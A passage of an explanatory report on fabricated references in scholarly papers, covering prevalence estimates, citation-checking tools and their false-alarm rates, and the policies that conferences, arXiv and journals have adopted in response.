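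The gap could also come from Zhao and colleagues' estimate, which is based on an excess of unmatched references and not on confirmed fabrications. If authors now cite more reports, datasets or very recent work than in 2022, or if publishers have changed how they format references, more real references will fail to match. One of Zhao and colleagues' own results suggests that the biomedical estimate may be too high. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by only 1.43 percentage points, or 143 papers in 10,000. A tenth of a typical list of 51 references is five, so these papers would account for at most about 700 of the 1,400 fabricated references. The rest could be in papers with more unmatched references or in papers that already had some. The breakdown may also average over a longer period than the rate for August 2025.

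### Conference papers checked by hand

Several smaller studies avoid both problems, because they don't need identifiers and people confirmed the fabrications.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. A program selected references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences and flagged those whose titles it couldn't find. This left 2,950 papers to check by hand, of which 295 (10 per cent) contained at least one fabricated reference. The share was 5 per cent among papers with one flagged reference and 61 per cent among those with four.

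Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, screened 113,588 references in computing education papers published since 2021. They searched manually for 464 suspicious ones and confirmed 30 as fabricated. These were in 14 papers, all published in 2025 or 2026. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the largest conference in the study, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

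GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. Its staff confirmed 100 fabricated references in 53 of them.

| Papers | Share with at least one confirmed fabricated reference |
| --- | --- |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 0.28% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 2.6% |
| EMNLP 2025 alone | 3.7% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% |
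| SIGCSE Technical Symposium 2026 | 2.3% |
| Biomedical papers in the *Lancet* audit, early 2026 | 0.36% |

These counts are probably low too. Sakai and colleagues ignored references to work outside arXiv and their own conferences, and Denny and colleagues counted only references containing information they could show to be false. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks at ACL 2026 still found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers.

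Computing researchers probably use language models more than doctors do, so their rate should be higher. But they seem unlikely to be 3 to 10 times more careless, so the *Lancet* figure is probably too low. On the other hand, if the 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 biomedical papers came one or two to a paper, about one paper in ten would have at least one, far more than any of the hand counts found.

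Sakai and colleagues also found that authors can pick up a fabricated reference without using AI. Google Scholar listed a nonexistent 2024 ACL paper, "Distraction-based attack prompts", which at least two papers have cited. Copying that entry would be a mistake, but a different one from asking a chatbot for references.

### Five types of failure

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 NeurIPS references by their most obvious fault:

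| Type | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total fabrication: nothing matches a real work | 66% | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" |
| Partial attribute corruption: real and invented details together | 27% | The authors of a real 2020 paper, with the wrong title and page numbers |
| Identifier hijacking: a working identifier that belongs to another paper | 4% | A preprint number that leads to different authors and a different title |
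| Placeholder: text that nobody filled in | 2% | An author called "Firstname Lastname" |
| Semantic hallucination: a plausible title that no work has | 1% | A 2023 article on reverse-engineering part of GPT-2, attributed to a real specialist |

Ansari also gave each of the 100 references a secondary type, and concludes that fabricated references get past reviewers by failing in several ways at once. But the categories overlap by definition, since a totally fabricated reference will nearly always have a plausible title that no work has. Semantic hallucination was the secondary type for 63. A more useful result is that 29 had identifier hijacking as their secondary type, which brings the total with hijacked identifiers to 33. A reviewer who clicked the link and saw a real paper might well have looked no further.

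The share of fabricated references that are entirely invented varies between studies. Ansari puts it at two thirds, while Denny and colleagues found no trace of a real paper in 13 of their 30. The other 17 had a real title with at least some invented authors. Part of the difference may come from how the studies find their cases. A tool that flags references it can't find will mostly catch entirely invented ones, whereas Denny and colleagues also looked for real titles with the wrong authors. Zhao and colleagues, who checked only titles, would have missed most of those 17.

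Ansari traced one fabricated reference to an earlier preprint that cited the same nonexistent paper, and suggests that a language model had learned it from that preprint. It may be more likely that the citing author copied it from the preprint's reference list, because Topaz and colleagues found that models hardly ever reproduced fabricated references already in print.

### How 17 per cent became 0.14 per cent

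All these studies rely on a program to read the reference lists, and errors in this step can badly distort the results, as İlter found. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0 per cent of the citations in 50 recent survey papers on language models led to no existing document. After a reader asked how this figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of errors, İlter rechecked the data and published a corrected rate of 0.14 per cent in November.

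The first audit had extracted text from PDF files, a process that often loses the spaces between words. When a DOI ran straight into the word "URL" and a web address, the program treated the whole string as the DOI. That DOI did not resolve, so the program recorded it as invented. In other places, the program mistook fragments of tables and captions for references. It extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

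For the second audit, İlter extracted 9,281 references from the papers' LaTeX source files, of which 9,012 were to scholarly works that İlter could check. Automated searches confirmed all but a few hundred, and İlter reviewed 326 by hand with help from an AI assistant. Thirteen were fabricated. Nine of these were mixtures of real parts, like the "ContrastiveMix" reference, and İlter could not trace the other four to any publication.

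İlter then looked up what the first audit had flagged:

| The 939 citations that the first audit called "phantoms" | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Real works, confirmed automatically | 652 |
| Real works with a wrong identifier, non-academic sources, or references that İlter could not check | 42 |
| Cases for manual review, none of them fabricated | 37 |
| Text that matched no reference in the source files | 208 |

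So the first audit had flagged none of the 13 fabricated references. Nine were in papers from which it had extracted nothing. The automated search was still unreliable when it read the source files. It labelled 49 references as likely fabrications, but only five were fabricated. It classed the other eight fabricated references as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones.

Subtracting the old rate, as Zhao and colleagues do, would have removed most of the 17 per cent, because İlter's first program would presumably have mangled the PDFs of surveys from 2020 too. But subtraction does not correct for changes in what papers cite. Even in the second audit, İlter's rules failed to recognise 79 blog posts, model descriptions, theses and similar sources, or 0.85 per cent of all references. That is about twice Zhao and colleagues' estimate for arXiv. If computing papers cite more of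 this material than they did in 2022, and GPT-4o-mini and Google Scholar fail to account for some of it, part of the excess on arXiv is not fabrication.

İlter's rate of 0.14 per cent is about a third of Zhao and colleagues' 0.39 per cent for arXiv, but it comes from a sample of only 50 papers, two of which contain 11 of the 13 fabricated references. Without those two papers, the rate would be about 0.02 per cent. The reported interval of 0.08 to 0.25 per cent assumes that every reference is independent, so it considerably understates the uncertainty.

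## How are fabricated references caught, and what follows?

The programs that researchers use to count fabricated references can also screen a manuscript before publication. An audit can correct its total for the program's usual error rate, but an editor has to decide whether a single author's reference is fabricated.

People find some fabricated references without software. Naddaf and Quill describe in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* how Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who tracks down fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited him. He didn't recognise the cited work, whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. But many of the people named in fabricated references don't exist, and others never check their citations, so publishers and conferences increasingly use software to find these references.

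### How a checker works

Most checkers follow roughly the same steps:

1. The program finds the reference list, usually in a PDF, and splits it into entries.
2. It divides each entry into fields, such as title, authors, journal, year and DOI.
3. It searches several databases for a matching record, because no single database covers everything.
4. It compares the fields, ignoring harmless differences such as initials in place of first names.
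5. It accepts the reference, flags it, or passes it to a person.

Errors in the second step affect everything after it. Li, Lin and Ma (2026) measured these errors for their checker, CiteTracer, in *Source or It Didn't Happen*. Hand-written rules extracted 85.6 per cent of author lists correctly, and a language model that reread the same text extracted 98.2 per cent. Also giving the model an image of the printed entry raised its accuracy on titles from 96.5 to 98.5 per cent, which still leaves about 15 misread titles in 1,000. Zhao and colleagues estimate that about 3 references in 1,000 are fabricated on arXiv and PubMed Central. Misread titles could therefore cause more false alarms than there are fabricated references, although not all of them will, since one wrong letter rarely prevents a match.

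CiteTracer first searches the sources that take the least work to check. It starts with its own store of known papers, then follows any link in the reference, then queries eight scholarly sources at once, and finally searches the web. After each stage it compares the reference's fields with the records it found and stops as soon as one matches, so a reference to a well-known paper takes almost no work to check.

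CiteAudit, the checker built by Shi and colleagues, uses a similar sequence but first compares each reference's embedding with those of references it has already verified. If the cosine similarity is above 0.92, it accepts the new reference without comparing the fields. A reference that adds one invented co-author to a real paper might well pass.

Of the two checkers, CiteAudit labels every reference real or fake, while CiteTracer has a third class for references that a person should look at. These include references with a name that may be a variant, such as "Kate" for "Katherine", a source that scholarly databases don't list, such as a blog post, or page numbers that no database records.

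### What current tools miss

In their July 2026 review, Badalova and Mayr tested five openly available reference checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified each reference by hand, and 33 had a serious fault, such as a wrong title, the wrong authors or a DOI that led nowhere.

| Checker | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
| --- | --- | --- |
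| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Catching 32 of the 33 faulty references doesn't show that RefChecker is accurate, because a program that flagged every reference would catch all 33. Some of the tools' failures probably come from what they were built for. HalluCiteChecker searches only local copies of three databases that mainly cover computing and physics, so it can't confirm papers from most other fields. HalRef expects PDFs in the layout used by ACL conferences and may have misread the others. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document, so the tools' ranking could easily change in another test. But the false-alarm rates, from 28 to 75 per cent, are so high that the ranking matters little.

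CiteAudit did better on a larger set taken from real papers, where it caught 444 of 467 faulty references and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 sound ones, or 5.2 per cent. On the same set, GPTZero caught 72 per cent of the faulty references and GPT-5.2 caught 78 per cent, but each wrongly flagged nearly half of the sound ones.

In another test by Shi and colleagues, which used entries taken straight from databases, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of 3,586 sound references. References in real papers are messier, with missing fields and odd abbreviations. Shi and colleagues argue that their two tests agree because GPTZero's catch rate was 72.4 per cent in both, but its false-alarm rate was 17 per cent in one and 47 per cent in the other. A checker's accuracy on clean entries is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat a real manuscript.

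Li and colleagues measured which types of errors the checkers missed. They changed one field at a time in real references, printed the results as PDFs, and counted how often each checker identified the right error.

| Changed field | CiteTracer | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPTZero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title | 100% | 72% | 53% | 26% | 51% |
| Authors | 99% | 77% | 49% | 23% | 35% |
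| Journal or conference | 99% | 90% | 90% | 57% | not checked |
| Year | 95% | 87% | 92% | 64% | 73% |
| Identifier | 100% | 96% | 97% | 65% | 33% |
| *Sound references called fabricated* | 6.8% | 4.9% | 2.0% | 6.8% | 37% |

The three chatbots were worst at spotting altered titles and author lists, which can still look plausible. Hallucinator, which compares only titles and authors, caught about a quarter of all the altered references.

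CiteTracer's near-perfect scores call for some caution because its developers also wrote the test and its list of error types. They also tried it on 957 references that conference chairs had already confirmed as fabricated. It flagged 929 and sent the other 28 to a person. This set was easier, since a typical reference had two or more faults, and it contained no sound references, so it can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate.

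### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a checker catches 95 per cent of fabricated references and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of real ones, which is better than any of these tools managed on real papers. If 0.3 per cent of references are fabricated, then out of 100,000 references, 300 are fabricated and the checker catches 285 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the 99,700 real references, or 997. The share of flagged references that are fabricated is

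$$\frac{285}{285+997}\approx 22\%$$

so nearly four flags in five are wrong. This happens because real references outnumber fabricated ones by more than 300 to 1, and even a small error rate on so many real references produces a lot of false alarms. The same sum with measured error rates gives much worse results:

| Checker | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right at 0.3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
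| Hypothetical checker | 95% | 1% | 22% |
| CiteTracer, from reference files | 99.8% | 3.3% | 8% |
| CiteAudit, on real papers | 95% | 5.2% | 5% |
| CiteTracer, from PDFs | 99.8% | 6.8% | 4% |
| RefChecker, in the July review | 97% | 51% | 0.6% |

The table slightly understates how often the tools' flags are right. In their tests, a real paper with the wrong authors counts as a catch, but the 0.3 per cent base rate covers only titles that don't exist. The base rate also varies by field. At the 1.9 per cent that Zhao and colleagues estimate for SSRN, 65 per cent of the hypothetical checker's flags would be right.

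The rate may also fall as models improve. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated Walters and Wilder's 2023 test and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated references. But the 2026 models that Topaz and colleagues tested on a harder task often did. If the share of fabricated references in manuscripts fell tenfold, to 0.03 per cent, fewer than 3 per cent of the hypothetical checker's flags would be correct.

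These figures rule out automatic rejection. A paper with 50 references, all of them real, would have a

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39\%$$

chance of at least one false flag from the hypothetical checker. A conference that rejected every flagged paper would turn away about two in five of the authors who had done nothing wrong. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in badly formatted papers, so fewer papers would be affected, but some authors would get several false flags each. For 95 per cent of flags to be right, the checker could wrongly flag only about one real reference in 6,600.

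Checkers are still useful for deciding which references a person should look at. A person who looked up the 1,282 flagged references would find 285 of the 300 fabricated ones without checking the other 98,718. But a conference with 20,000 submissions of 50 references each would have about 12,800 flags to check. At five minutes each, the checks would take more than 1,000 hours, most of it spent confirming that real papers exist.

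Checking the papers with the most flags first would save time, since Sakai and colleagues found that these are far more likely to contain a fabricated reference. But a conference that checked only those papers would miss many cases, because most papers with fabricated references contain just one or two.

### What conferences do

According to a statement by ACL, the organisers of the ACL 2026 conference screened the final versions of accepted papers with an automated system, and senior organisers then reviewed every flagged citation. They confirmed that over 100 papers cited work that doesn't exist, and rejected all of those papers. Reviewers had already found many such references earlier in the process, and the organisers had also rejected those submissions on formal grounds (a desk rejection).

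The chairs didn't say which system they used. One of them, David Jurgens, wrote HalRef, the checker that wrongly flagged 53 of 71 valid references in the July review. HalRef should work much better on papers in ACL's layout, but whichever system the chairs used, they needed people to check its results. ACL's executive later required the rejected papers to go through the normal resubmission process, so the authors lost their place at the conference but can try again.

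ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, rejected 647 submissions for fabricated references. Li and colleagues collected 807 such references from these submissions. If this collection is complete, at least 487 of the submissions, or about three quarters, were rejected for a single fabricated reference. ICML, another machine learning conference, and ACM CCS, a security conference, have announced similar policies.

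In January 2026, after GPTZero reported fabricated references in some accepted NeurIPS papers, the conference's organisers told *Fortune* that wrong references did not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. They said an author might only have asked a model to format a citation.

### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv has the harshest rule. FlowingData (2026) reproduces the announcement by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check what a language model wrote, they get a one-year ban. After that, arXiv accepts their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first. Dietterich's examples of such evidence are hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make further changes.

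The rule is more flexible in practice. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and that only some will first have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers. arXiv holds all co-authors responsible if they consented to the submission. It would let a collaboration of thousands decide the main sanction itself.

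An algorithm finds suspect papers, and readers can report others. According to The Next Web, a section chair must confirm each ban, and authors can appeal. This confirmation is very important because, as the base-rate calculation shows, an algorithm's flag alone is far from conclusive.

Research integrity experts welcomed the ban on authors who submit AI content but doubted that anyone could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Sigurðsson says testing and installing tools is harder than finding them, because they soon become outdated as models change and authors adapt.

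### What journals do

Journals have been slower to act on papers they have already published. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？因为虚假引用，他们的文章被知名期刊撤了* that when the *Lancet* audit came out in May 2026, publishers had neither retracted nor corrected 98.4 per cent of the 2,810 affected papers, which means they had acted on about 45. A spokesperson for the *Science* journals said that the journals already check references automatically and had found no fabricated ones in their published papers. *NEJM* and *JAMA* also said they had tools for this, and the publisher PLOS was still exploring them.

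The retractions so far involve quite different kinds of author. In December 2025, a Springer Nature journal retracted a study of falling fertility in Hong Kong, and the study's corresponding author, a professor, stepped down as associate dean. In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper by an American high school student who had used AI to find and understand sources. The journal also found signs that someone had manipulated the peer review.

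In November, Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial on academic freedom from the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* because it contained fake references. The journal's editors had written it and could not explain how the references got there, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026).

### The PNAS commentary

One retraction shows how easily authors can avoid fabricated references. In September 2025, *PNAS* published a commentary on immune tissue in the membranes around the ageing brain. The two authors had a list of PubMed numbers for their sources and asked Microsoft Copilot to turn the numbers into formatted references, as 李 and 梅 explain. They did not check the result. Most of the dozen or so references matched nothing in public databases. *PNAS* retracted the commentary in July 2026, partly because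 the authors had also broken the journal's rules by using AI to draw a figure.

If Copilot worked from memory, this was close to the worst task to give it, because a model can infer almost nothing about a paper from its identifier. Looking the paper up in a database is easy. PubMed returns the authors, title, journal and year for any identifier, and a few lines of ordinary code can put them in the journal's format. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* describes a small tool, clibib, that fetches finished entries from the server behind the reference manager Zotero. Either method would have prevented the fabricated references. If the authors had mistyped an identifier, the lookup would have returned a real paper on some unrelated subject, which they could have spotted by reading the list.

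### Is one fabricated reference enough?

The commentary was apparently based on real sources, which the model garbled. People disagree about whether authors should lose a paper over such a mistake.

In a comment published with the *Lancet* audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference because everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of it. Retraction Watch quotes their hope that retractions would make authors check their references more carefully. ACL's chairs also treat inventing a citation as a serious breach of ethics, whether a person or a program invented it.

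Dietterich's argument is more about evidence than blame. If the authors didn't check the model's references, he says, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that a review may rely on a paper with fabricated references, and that other papers may then repeat its claims until they look like a consensus.

One argument against strict penalties is that hallucinated references are, as a colleague of the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis put it, "very much typos" that do not change a paper's conclusions. A sound experiment is still sound if one of the paper's 50 references is wrong. Another common objection is that misconduct requires intent. Li and colleagues make a related point about their own tool, warning that a bibliographic error does not prove deliberate wrongdoing. Joint responsibility also means that a co-author who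 ran the experiments can be banned from arXiv for a year over a reference that somebody else added.

Much of this depends on whether Dietterich is right that a fabricated reference predicts other errors. That seems plausible when most of a paper's references are fabricated, and less so when only one is. Researchers could test it by checking whether papers with one fabricated reference have more errors in their data and calculations than similar papers with none. Until somebody does, a conference has better grounds for rejecting a submission than a journal has for retracting a paper, because a rejected author can correct the list and resubmit within months, while a retraction is permanent and means readers should disregard the results.

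The penalties also don't cover unsupported citations, which these checkers can't detect and which can mislead a reader more than a fabricated reference. Authors who fear a ban will presumably run a checker before they submit. This would remove the fabricated references, which Dietterich relies on as a sign of carelessness, but leave the unsupported citations in place.

### Changing what papers have to cite

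In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, published in August 2026, Spinellis first suggests a technical remedy. Every paper's file would include the official record for each reference that has a DOI, taken from the agency that registered it. A program could then compare the two exactly, without reading a PDF, and count the references that need a manual check. This would remove the main source of false alarms, but it would not cover references without a DOI.

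Spinellis doubts that this is worth doing. In his view, many references serve to make a paper look scientific, and making them accurate only improves that appearance. A long reference list used to show that the author had studied the field, because compiling it took a lot of work, but a model can now produce one in seconds. He also thinks that committees should stop using citation counts to judge influence if models are choosing the citations. As an example of good science without a long reference list, he gives Einstein's paper on special relativity, which has no references.

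He therefore proposes that journals and conferences stop requiring extensive references and stop allowing extra pages for them. Authors would cite only what their claims need. Instead of the usual related-work section, they would submit the record of an AI-assisted literature search, including its queries, the papers it found and the analysis.

Shorter lists would be easier to check by hand, and a reviewer could see from the record which searches the authors had run. But readers also use reference lists to find earlier work, not only to judge the author, and Einstein wrote for a much smaller field. The record would also leave out any work the searches missed. Automated searches missed many of the copies in Gupta and Pruthi's test, so a reviewer would still have to run some searches independently.
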